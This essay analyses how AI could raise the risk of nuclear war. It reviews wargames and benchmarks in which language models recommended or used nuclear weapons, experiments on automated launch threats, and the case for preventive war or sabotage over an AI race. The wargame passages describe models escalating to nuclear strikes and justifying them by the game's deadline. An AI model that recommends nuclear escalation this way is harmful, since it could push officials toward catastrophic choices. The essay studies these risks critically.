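Payne's scoring favoured the more aggressive side. After each turn, the player who had made the higher-ranked move gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a lead of five points won the game. A threat against cities had its full effect only if a player had already used a nuclear weapon. The models received the territorial balance after every turn, so they could have learned that escalation gained territory. A restrained player would usually lose to an aggressive one under these rules, so GPT-5.2's four defeats are weak evidence that restraint fails in real crises.

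The rules also left out much of what deters real leaders. When GPT-5.2 attacked Gemini's cities on turn 19 of one game, the match ended before Gemini could retaliate. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths and anything that would have happened after the last turn did not count against the winner. Facing defeat at another deadline, GPT-5.2 justified a nuclear strike partly by saying that "there is no future turn to recover," which was true in the game. In the first-strike calculation, the rules made *L₁*, the loss from retaliation, close to zero for any strike that ended the game.

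Some of a model's apparent character may come from the role it was assigned. In the instructions, Payne described one of the two leaders, Premier Beta, as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, with a decision style that was "intuitive with bravado." Gemini later used the same phrase for its own style, so it was at least partly repeating its instructions. Payne answers that each model played both leaders and that the differences between models persisted. Gemini called unpredictability a strategy on 29 per cent of its turns and GPT-5.2 never did, which suggests that the assigned role was not the only influence.

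The scoring probably affected the models' predictions less than it affected their moves. On average, GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' aggression, Gemini overestimated it, and Claude was about right. An adviser with Gemini's bias would raise *p*, a leader's estimate of the chance that the rival is about to attack. An adviser with GPT-5.2's bias would lower *p*, but might leave the leader unprepared. Large errors were also fairly common. For each model, between 6 and 11 per cent of predictions were at least 200 points too low, on a scale where conventional war and limited nuclear use were 350 points apart.

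### Eight models, 380,000 answers

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used a very large number of single questions instead of a long game. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. Half were about how far a state should escalate a crisis, and the rest were about arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, or whether to build nuclear weapons.

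The team turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model was advising and adding sentences about the stakes. It gave each prompt to eight American and Chinese models five times, shuffling the order of the answer choices. In the escalation scenarios, the models had to recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers to the escalation scenarios. Threats were much more common. The share of answers recommending either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. A single score for aggressiveness would hide the mix in Gemini's answers, because it recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58 per cent of its answers, but also recommended nuclear use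 most often.

In scenarios that were identical except for the country being advised, the models recommended a nuclear option in an average of 31 per cent of answers for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and about 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different nuclear policies and Pakistan threatens to use nuclear weapons early in a war. In a small sample that the team read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

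Wording mattered less than the choice of country. Adding that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the nuclear share for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. The effect on the other five was too small to distinguish from chance. Other research suggests that a model's answers can depend on things that should not matter. Jensen and colleagues cite a study in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

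The models often answered the same prompt differently. All five answers to an escalation prompt matched only 43 per cent of the time, and for 24 per cent of prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this for 42 per cent of prompts. This inconsistency is a serious problem for anyone using a model as an adviser. If a model recommends a nuclear option one time in five, an official who asks once will probably not see that recommendation, but one who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Someone who already wanted to make a nuclear threat could keep asking until the model recommended one.

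Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. The multiple-choice format may partly explain this. When the team repeated a few of the arms-control questions with "none of the above" as an option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and each time they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. They chose it in only 19 per cent of answers to the escalation questions.

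GPT-5.2 is the only model that both Payne and Jensen and colleagues tested. It reached at least limited nuclear use in 64 per cent of its appearances in Payne's games, but recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark. Part of the gap arises because Payne's figure counts whole games, while the benchmark counts single decisions. Most of the rest probably comes from the setting, because in Payne's games GPT-5.2 could lose and its opponent was escalating too. Claude shows a similar contrast, but Payne used Sonnet 4 and Jensen and colleagues used Sonnet 4.5, so a change in the model may explain some of it.

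### Comparing models with people

Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold." In a blog post quoted by Common Dreams, he wrote that they had "little sense of horror or revulsion" at all-out nuclear war. Both remarks imply that people would behave differently, but no people played Payne's game. *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, an unsigned critique from skyresearch, makes this point well but gets some of the tournament's details wrong. The benchmark has no human answers either.

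Max Lamparth and colleagues came closer to the missing comparison in 2024, when they gave both language models and national security experts a simulated crisis between the United States and China. There were 214 experts, according to skyresearch. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues say only that they could be. Both note that the models' choices shifted when the researchers changed the scenario. The game had no nuclear options, so it is only indirect evidence about nuclear use, and the models it used are now several generations old.

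People also use nuclear weapons in games. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, describe wargames that Jacquelyn Schneider and two colleagues ran with military officers, officials and academics from around the world. Some teams could disable the rival's nuclear command network with a cyberattack, and many of them did. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of these teams launched a nuclear attack. These figures can't be compared directly with Payne's 95 per cent, because the games had different rules and lengths. They do show that a model's use of nuclear weapons in a game isn't enough to prove that the model is more reckless than a person.

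Neither the players in Schneider's games nor the models in Payne's had anything real at stake. This is a flaw in experiments with people, who might be far more careful in a real crisis. It may matter less in tests of AI advisers, which would have nothing to lose in a real crisis either. Payne thinks fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962 and that models may lack anything equivalent.

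### Threats that a machine would carry out

People's beliefs about AI could also affect a crisis. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports three experiments carried out in Britain between 2023 and 2024, including the survey in which British members of parliament (MPs) became more willing to abandon Estonia. All three described a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against the invaders. In one version Putin keeps control of the launch, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically if it detects such an attack.

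| | 800 citizens, September 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the automated threat more believable? | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference |
| Did it make people more willing to back down? | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |
| Did a nuclear accident seem more likely? | Yes, by 13 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference |

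In an August 2026 commentary, Schwartz and Horowitz wrote that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. Each claim holds for only two of the three groups. The MPs put the chance of a Russian nuclear attack at about 39 per cent in both versions, yet they were less willing to cross Putin's line when the launch was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, or that they thought retreat would be easier to justify to voters. The study design may also have contributed, because the MPs read both versions of the explicit threat while each citizen read only one. Reading both could have drawn the MPs' attention to the difference.

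Making the nuclear threat explicit raised the MPs' opposition to crossing Putin's line more than automating it did. On a seven-point scale, their opposition averaged 2.5 after a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons, 2.8 after an explicit threat and 3.0 after an automated one. A leader could therefore get most of the deterrent effect by making an explicit threat and keeping control of the launch.

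It is unclear whether automated threats raise or lower the probability of nuclear war. If they work, some governments may be tempted to build systems that could launch by mistake. But a threat that makes the other side back down could also end that crisis without a shot, though Estonia would be worse off. The experiments measured only how the targets of a threat respond, not whether any leader would accept the loss of control. Respondents were also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, which would be very hard to confirm in reality.

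### From a model's answer to a leader's order

Several steps separate a model's answer in a test from a nuclear launch. Suppose that in a certain kind of crisis a model would recommend nuclear use with probability *m* and human advisers would recommend it with probability *h*. Let *i* be the chance that the leader follows the model when the two disagree. Then, roughly,

change in the chance of nuclear use = *i* × (*m* − *h*).

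If *m* is 2 per cent, *h* is 1 per cent and *i* is 10 per cent, the model raises the chance of nuclear use in each such crisis by 0.1 percentage points. If human advisers would have recommended nuclear use 3 per cent of the time, the same model would lower the chance by 0.1 percentage points. These numbers are invented, and the experiments cannot supply real values for most of them. Jensen and colleagues estimated *m* for their own scenarios. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with experts, but only on the use of conventional force. None of the experiments measured *i*, which depends on how far leaders defer to software.

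The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Payne used a version of Claude Sonnet 4 from May 2025, nine months before the paper appeared. Payne expected newer versions to replace all three models shortly, and by late 2026 they had. Newer models might be more restrained, or better at finding reasons to escalate. A government would add its own instructions, documents and tools, and Jensen and colleagues warn that a model customized in this way may behave differently from the basic models they tested.

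These studies therefore do not establish that AI makes first use of nuclear weapons more likely, but they make that claim somewhat more plausible, mainly because GPT-5.2's restraint disappeared when the story and the deadline changed. Leaders in a real crisis would also face deadlines and threats to their survival, and nobody could test a model in advance on their exact situation.

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues want language models to make nuclear decisions. They defend the tests because models may still shape the assessments and options that reach the people who do. A model that never recommends a strike could still make nuclear threats seem ordinary to officials by regularly including them among the options it drafts. Jensen and colleagues worry that this would further weaken norms of restraint that are already under strain. The tests can reveal such a tendency without accurately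 predicting a real crisis, because giving several models the same questions shows which of them recommend nuclear options more often. In the benchmark, GLM did so almost three times as often as ERNIE, which a defence ministry would want to know before choosing either model.

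## The race for advanced AI as a cause of war

States could go to war over AI even if no military had put AI in its weapons. A government that expects its rival's AI laboratories to give that rival lasting dominance may prefer to fight while it still can, or threaten to attack unless the work stops. Political scientists call such an attack preventive war. The risk is structural, because the government fears AI that works as intended.

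Let *q* be the chance, in a leader's mind, that the rival will gain a decisive lead, and *D* the loss from living under its dominance. Let *s* be the chance that an attack would prevent this, and *C* the cost of attacking, including retaliation. Waiting costs *qD* on average. Attacking costs *C* plus (1 − *s*)*qD*, since the attack may fail, so it looks better only when

*q* × *s* > *C*/*D*.

Suppose *D* is 100 and bombing the rival's data centres would bring losses of 60. A leader who was 80 per cent sure of the rival's coming lead, and gave the bombing a 70 per cent chance of success, would hold back, because the expected gain is 0.8 × 0.7 × 100, or 56. If covert sabotage would bring losses of 5, the same leader would try it even with a one-in-ten chance of success, because the expected gain would be 8. Sabotage therefore becomes tempting much earlier than open war, and a leader who misjudges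 the rival's response to it could start a war by accident. Unlike the first-strike calculation, this one applies even if the leader does not expect the rival to attack.

The argument that the AI race could cause a war has five premises:

1. A state that got far enough ahead in AI would gain a lead that others could not reverse.
2. Its rival believes this.
3. The rival can see the lead coming in time to act.
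4. An attack would stop the leading state, or delay it long enough to matter.
5. The two states cannot find a bargain that both prefer to fighting.

### Whether the lead would be decisive

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made the best-known case for the first premise in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain how one country might get far ahead of the others. That country's AI systems would take over AI research completely, with each generation designing the next, a process they call an intelligence recursion. The country could then invent weapons faster than anyone could copy them, and might even escape nuclear deterrence.

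The United States and China are close in AI capability, so Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that either could gain a decisive advantage. MyJoyOnline's *AI superpower ambitions take centre stage as Trump and Xi meet* reported in September 2026 that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by only a few months. Donald Trump put the American lead at about a year, according to Știrile ProTV's *Trump respinge scenariul extincției provocate de AI*. But if AI made research ten times faster, a country that reached that point six months before its rival would do five years' worth of ordinary research in that time.

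Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no single step in capability has to be decisive. A country at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also treats the size of the gap as what matters, so reaching ASI a week earlier would not bring supremacy. Spies could also close the gap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies' security generally reaches level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 would keep out a determined and well-resourced state.

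The leading state would also have to turn its AI into wealth and weapons, and CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) warns that this could sometimes be unworkable. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a huge economic and conventional military lead would not make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed rival. If Fearon is right, a nuclear state that fell behind might lose influence and wealth but would keep its independence, and *D* would be much smaller than Hendrycks and Khoja suppose.

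### What leaders say about winning

A mistaken belief that a rival will soon gain a decisive lead could be enough to start a preventive war, as Karl Mueller of RAND points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues.

Trump talks as if the race will have one winner. At the United Nations in September 2026, he said that whoever won superintelligence would win, and that the United States was ahead "by a lot," according to Republic World's *‘Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence’*. The same month he told a White House audience that a country would be either the winner or the loser (Moskovsky Komsomolets' *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (2026)). When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI urged developers to slow down, he refused, citing competition with China, as Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'* reports.

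These statements are weak evidence that Trump expects the loser of the race to be at the winner's mercy. He usually compares AI with the industrial revolution, which made some countries richer and stronger than others over several decades. He also leads the country that is ahead, and the usual version of the mechanism depends on fear in the country that is behind.

Evidence about China is mixed. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told the BBC that Beijing very much sees AI as a race and a source of power. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society thinks Beijing cares more about spreading AI through the economy. CNAS finds that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is still less central there than in Silicon Valley. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, published earlier in 2026, Mazarr concluded from most reports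 on Chinese official thinking that Chinese experts did not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. The second premise therefore looks false for now, though a sudden American breakthrough could make it true.

Beliefs about what the winner would gain seem to affect the risks people will consider. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants discussed how the United States should respond if China might reach AGI first. How seriously they took options that could damage crisis stability depended on what they thought the first country would gain. The newsletter Import AI points out that advisers who explain how powerful AI may become could help leaders prepare, but could also persuade them that a preventive attack is worthwhile.

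### How soon and how fast

Forecasts of when AI will match the best human AI researchers differ by a decade or more. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) says that AI able to replace them will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), expects AI to match them within a couple of years. In a debate Patel published that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation, a more demanding standard, was 2040.

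If the early forecasts for advanced AI are right, governments have little time to build trust or agree on inspections. A later arrival would give diplomats more time and a lagging state more chances to catch up.

The speed of progress after that point matters at least as much. David Abecassis, a critic of *Superintelligence Strategy*, has argued that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. Mazarr expects many small steps, with progress uneven across fields and many of the benefits taking years to arrive. A recursion lasting months may be the most dangerous, because a rival would have time to notice and attack but perhaps not to catch up. If states expected the process to take only days, they could not wait for clear evidence and might act on a rumour.

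Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* offers a framework for judging when states would attack. It finds attack most likely when leaders expect that the first state with advanced AI would gain a quick, decisive and lasting advantage. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, analyses three scenarios and concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms. It also finds that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This is plausible because a state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, and may have used it to reduce the losses it would suffer by attacking.

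The third premise also requires that a rival can see what is happening. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not a better algorithm. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* identifies this as a weakness in any plan that depends on stopping a rival in time. Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the main danger is the long period of uncertainty before AGI, and suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in another chapter that speed makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. Kreps's proposal also depends on openness, which is unlikely from governments that think the winner takes everything.

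Great uncertainty about how rapid AI progress will affect the risk of nuclear war is itself bad news. Strange Cities' *AI takeoff and nuclear war* uses an example in which such progress is equally likely to raise or lower the yearly risk tenfold. If the risk is now 1 per cent, it would become either 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent, an average of about 5 per cent. The average is higher than the current risk because that risk is already fairly low, which limits how much a large fall can reduce it.

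### Whether an attack would work

An attacker could strike a rival's data centres, infiltrate its laboratories or cut off its supply of chips. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Iran has already hit Amazon data centres with missiles, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*.

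Mazarr doubts that this would scale up to an attack on a great power. The United States and China each have hundreds of AI-related sites, and he thinks neither could hit all the sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that bombing data centres would not stop progress in algorithms and chips, which would eventually make the largest data centres unnecessary. An attack would therefore only delay the leading state. If the delay was a year and the state's lead was six months, the attacker would be ahead, and the victim would then have the same reason to strike.

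History gives some reason to think that great powers would not attack each other's AI programmes. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it, even though China had not yet tested a bomb. A state that bombed American or Chinese data centres today would risk nuclear retaliation.

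American analysts have nevertheless begun to discuss it. CNAS recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI. In passages that TechRadar quotes, the author, Jacob Stokes, considers sabotage and cyberattack before turning to missiles and bombs, which he calls "the most dangerous" option. TechRadar's headline made this sound like a call to bomb China. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, published in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, called such talk "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warned that it could become official policy. One side can thus see the other's contingency planning as a statement of intent.

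### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think states can keep the peace by threatening sabotage. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If any state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project. The bid should therefore fail, and expecting this should deter states from trying.

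The sabotage would escalate in stages, from covert interference with model training to open cyberattacks and finally physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to discuss in advance what would trigger each stage. One red line they propose is using AI to develop more capable AI without human involvement. They also recommend inspections and advise states not to protect their data centres so heavily that rivals see it as preparation for a breakout. In their view, a voluntary halt would fail without a way to detect and stop cheating, and the threat of sabotage would give governments a reason to accept inspections.

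Mazarr thinks this gets the nuclear analogy backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM depends on the constant possibility of a first strike. Each side would study the other's AI for signs of danger "with an intensity verging on paranoia," as he and two colleagues put it, and a misreading could start a war. A state might also race in secret, hoping to finish before anyone noticed.

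Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race itself creates these dangers. States would spy on each other's laboratories and prepare attacks even if no one had proposed MAIM, so it is better to agree on the rules. They also deny that red lines must be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the limit.

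The cyberattack example is less reassuring when applied to AI. Everyone would notice a collapsed power grid, but a rival would have to infer from stolen documents or electricity use that a laboratory's AI systems were recursively improving AI. If its spies were wrong, the rival might attack a project that had crossed no red line.

The lower stages of sabotage may not last either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect laboratories to use AI to find and repair their own security flaws. If cyberattacks stopped working, missiles would be the only threat left, and a state that wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous system might fire them. For deterrence to work, the two sides would also need to share beliefs about superintelligence, since a government that didn't take the danger seriously might not believe that anyone would attack over it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think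 deterrence deserves study, because an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear escalation, and they can't say which would be worse.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would probably work best for a few years, between states that already agree about the danger and can inspect each other's data centres. Those states would also find it easiest to agree on limits on AI without threatening each other.

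### Whether racing pays

Supporters of a race often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change the payoffs in this model. The table shows the payoffs for one country.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races, as supporters see it | 4 | 2 |
| Country races, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see it | 3 | 1 |

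They lower the payoff when both countries race because a race would increase several dangers at once, including preventive war and loss of control over AI, and would leave less time to negotiate or calm a crisis. They also lower the payoff from racing alone because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage.

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true only if "dominant" means better whatever the rival does. Racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a country that could not influence its rival would lose nothing by racing.

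Their case depends on the claim that restraint makes the rival less likely to race. If *r* is the chance that the rival races when the country does, and *h* the chance when it holds back, holding back has the higher average payoff when

*h* < ⅔*r*.

If a rival would race 90 per cent of the time when a country races, restraint is the better choice only if it cuts that chance to below 60 per cent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers means much, so the exact figure should not be taken seriously. Restraint would still need to have a large effect on the rival, and they give reasons to expect one but no measurement. They cite a 2025 review that found no public evidence of a Chinese race to AGI, which suggests that China's government had not yet committed to one at the time.

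### Whether rivals could strike a bargain

If war would leave both states worse off than a compromise, they should be able to agree on one. But a state about to become much stronger cannot easily make a credible promise not to use its strength later. For example, Hendrycks and Khoja say that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, but admits that they trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough. Such a promise would also mainly reassure the leading state. The state that is behind needs to know that it will not end up at the other's mercy, so Mazarr also proposes restraint in the use of new capabilities and continued investment to avoid falling far behind. Mueller suggests technology-sharing agreements, which would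 reduce the gap that makes the weaker state afraid, but a government that wants to win the race has little reason to offer them.

Verification is harder for AI than it was for missiles. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe note that military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military systems distinguishable from civilian ones, for instance through separate hardware. This would help a state judge what its rival's armed forces were using, but the rival could still gain the lead it feared through a civilian laboratory.

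Shared risks such as misuse could create conditions for cooperation, according to the game models in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, and in September the White House announced an agreement to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. The channel could help clear up a false report about a laboratory, but it would not limit what either side builds. Xi had called for international cooperation in July. In November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

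A state can also reduce the temptation to attack without a bargain. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled weapons, whoever gets ahead. In the inequality, resilience lowers the attacker's *s*, and confidence in surviving a rival's lead lowers *D*. This strategy conflicts with MAIM, which needs data centres to stay vulnerable.

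### Six ways to war

Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak of RAND examined preventive war as one of six possible causes in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*, a 2025 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They concluded that AI probably won't cause the next major war.

| Possible cause | How it could lead to war |
|---|---|
| Shift in the balance of power | A state that gains a large advantage sees new opportunities for aggression |
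| Preventive war | A state attacks to stop a rival from gaining such an advantage |
| Cheaper aggression | AI reduces the human and material cost of fighting |
| Upheaval at home | Leaders start a conflict abroad to distract from economic and social disruption |
| Accidental action | A military AI system does something nobody intended |
| Distorted decisions | AI tools give leaders wrong or very hawkish advice |

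RAND's summary gives three reasons why none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises, and nuclear weapons discourage aggression. Institutions, human oversight and crisis-management procedures also limit the damage from mistakes.

These reasons apply more to some causes of war than to others. Nuclear deterrence strongly discourages a leader who wants a war to distract the public or who expects few losses from fighting. It does less to prevent an accidental war, which nobody chooses to start. It could also fail to stop a weaker state from starting a preventive war if that state expected its rival's AI to make the weaker state's nuclear weapons useless, because it would then lose its deterrent by waiting. The conclusion also covers only direct triggers, and leaves open how much AI might worsen a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan.

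Preventive war over AI deserves its own entry among the risk factors more than false alarms do. It could kill millions without the use of nuclear weapons, and some measures against it, such as inspecting data centres or agreeing on what counts as a dangerous AI project, would have little place in nuclear weapons policy.

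## From a failed crisis to deaths on a global scale

A state could use a nuclear weapon without causing a global catastrophe. One warhead exploding over the open sea might kill nobody, and both sides might then stop. For first use to lead to mass death, more weapons usually have to follow, and many of them have to hit cities. On some definitions the harm must also reach countries that took no part in the war. Roughly,

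P(global catastrophe | first use) = *u* × *c* × *g*,

where *u* is the chance that more nuclear weapons follow, *c* the chance that the war then spreads to many cities, and *g* the chance that the resulting deaths pass the chosen threshold. With invented values of 50, 50 and 80 per cent, one first use in five would end in a global catastrophe. Experts' guesses about the early steps differ enormously, and *g* depends partly on an unresolved argument about smoke.

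### After the first weapon

For *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025) asked experts to estimate the probability of each step of escalation. They held three one-day workshops in 2024, in Washington on North Korea, in London on Russia and at Stanford on China. Each had 12 to 14 participants, including nuclear specialists, country experts and forecasters with strong records.

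Each workshop considered four fictional crises set in 2029, and in every one 25 people had already died. In one Korean scenario, the United States prepares to store nuclear warheads at a South Korean air base. North Korea fires at allied aircraft during an exercise and misses. The allies destroy the missile battery, killing 12 soldiers, and North Korean missiles then kill 13 people at the base. Participants estimated the chance that a crisis would climb from each level to the next:

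1. another 100 people die;
2. the adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert;
3. the adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region;
4. the United States uses one;
5. the adversary attacks a US state with nuclear weapons.

They could also give a probability to jumps that skipped levels.

For one of the China scenarios, participants' estimates of the chance of reaching the top level differed by twenty orders of magnitude. Kwong and colleagues illustrate the gap by imagining that the crisis happened once every second. By one participant's estimate, a nuclear attack on a US state would come after 11 seconds on average, which implies a probability of about 9 per cent per crisis. By another's, it would take more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. Modest disagreements about each step can produce very large disagreements about the overall probability, because the steps' probabilities are multiplied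 together. Giving each of the five steps a 10 per cent chance yields 1 in 100,000, while giving each a 1 per cent chance yields 1 in 10 billion.

Participants' estimates varied too widely to show whether crises with North Korea, Russia or China were the most dangerous. Their fields of expertise did not explain the variation, although in a separate survey described by the Belfer Center, nuclear experts gave higher odds of a nuclear catastrophe than superforecasters did.

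There was more agreement about what would follow first use. In about two-thirds of the answers, the most likely outcome was that a nuclear war would end after the adversary's regional strike, the next most likely was that it would end after American nuclear use, and the least likely was that it would reach an attack on a US state. The language models in Payne's games were less restrained and rarely backed down after a nuclear strike.

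Some of the experts' optimism probably comes from the study's broad definition of nuclear use, which included a test or demonstration outside the adversary's territory. Participants generally thought a test or demonstration was the most likely form of first use, and doubted that the United States would respond to it with a nuclear weapon. Their optimism is therefore weaker evidence about a war that begins with a strike on a base or a city.

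A war that began with a false warning might be much harder to stop. A leader who believes that hundreds of missiles are on their way has little reason to fire a demonstration shot. A leader who launched at once would be trying to use the country's own missiles before they were destroyed, so the first use could involve hundreds of warheads. In the formula, *u* and perhaps *c* would be close to 1 from the start. AI errors in warning systems could therefore account for a larger share of the risk of catastrophe than of first uses. If an AI adviser instead recommended a single warning shot, the war would have a better chance of stopping there.

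Kwong and colleagues did not study AI, but their results suggest caution about relying on any single account of escalation. On average, each participant's estimates implied a 70 to 75 per cent chance that an all-out war would follow one particular route out of sixteen. But participants disagreed about which route was likeliest, naming at least five for every scenario. In the Korean workshop, one participant was almost certain that an attack on a US state would come straight from the initial crisis, while another was certain that it would come through every level of escalation in turn. A plausible account of how a chatbot's mistake leads to a missile launch can therefore still describe only one of many routes.

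Participants also disagreed about whether the cause of a crisis would still matter after someone used a nuclear weapon. If it would not, a war that AI helped start would be no easier or harder to end than any other war that reached that point.

Kwong and colleagues calculated that the last steps would be the most worth preventing, but participants struggled to suggest practical ways to do so. Nuclear alerts early in a crisis looked more manageable. The estimates implied that if an adversary alerted its nuclear forces, there was a 40 to 45 per cent chance it would do so before another 100 people had died. AI could matter at this stage too, because a government that thinks AI can help a rival find its missile trucks has a reason to move them early.

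The researchers regret using a different rival at each workshop, which made the results hard to compare, and some participants found conditional probabilities difficult. All the scenarios involved the United States, so the study gives no estimate for a war between India and Pakistan, the case whose climate effects scientists have studied most closely.

Governments act on such estimates anyway. Kwong and colleagues cite the journalist Bob Woodward, who reported that in autumn 2022 American intelligence estimated a 50 per cent chance that Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled his troops in Kherson. Fear of such an order apparently led Washington to begin a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow against it.

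### Deaths from the explosions

American war planners expected enormous death tolls long before anyone studied nuclear war's effect on the climate. According to Maas and colleagues, a 1955 plan would have killed about 60 million people in the Soviet Union, and the 1962 plan about 285 million in the Soviet and Chinese blocs. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear planning at the time, later recalled an estimate of up to 600 million deaths, nearly a fifth of humanity, when fallout over neutral and allied countries was included.

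Arsenals have since shrunk from more than 70,000 warheads to about 12,500, according to *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes of extinction. It presents the work of Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) as one side of a scientific dispute about what the remaining weapons could do. In their smallest scenario, India and Pakistan explode 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, and kill 27 million people directly. In their largest, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each hit the United States, Russia, China and several American allies and kill 360 million.

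Xia and colleagues assume that all these weapons hit urban targets. A war fought mainly against missile silos, ships and remote bases would kill fewer people and burn fewer buildings. The estimates therefore apply only to a nuclear war that has spread to cities.

### From burning cities to empty shelves

According to the theory of nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities could cool the whole planet. The flash of heat from a nuclear explosion can ignite materials kilometres away, and the blast that follows starts more fires by wrecking buildings. If the fuel is dense enough, the fires can merge into a firestorm, whose column of hot air carries soot upwards.

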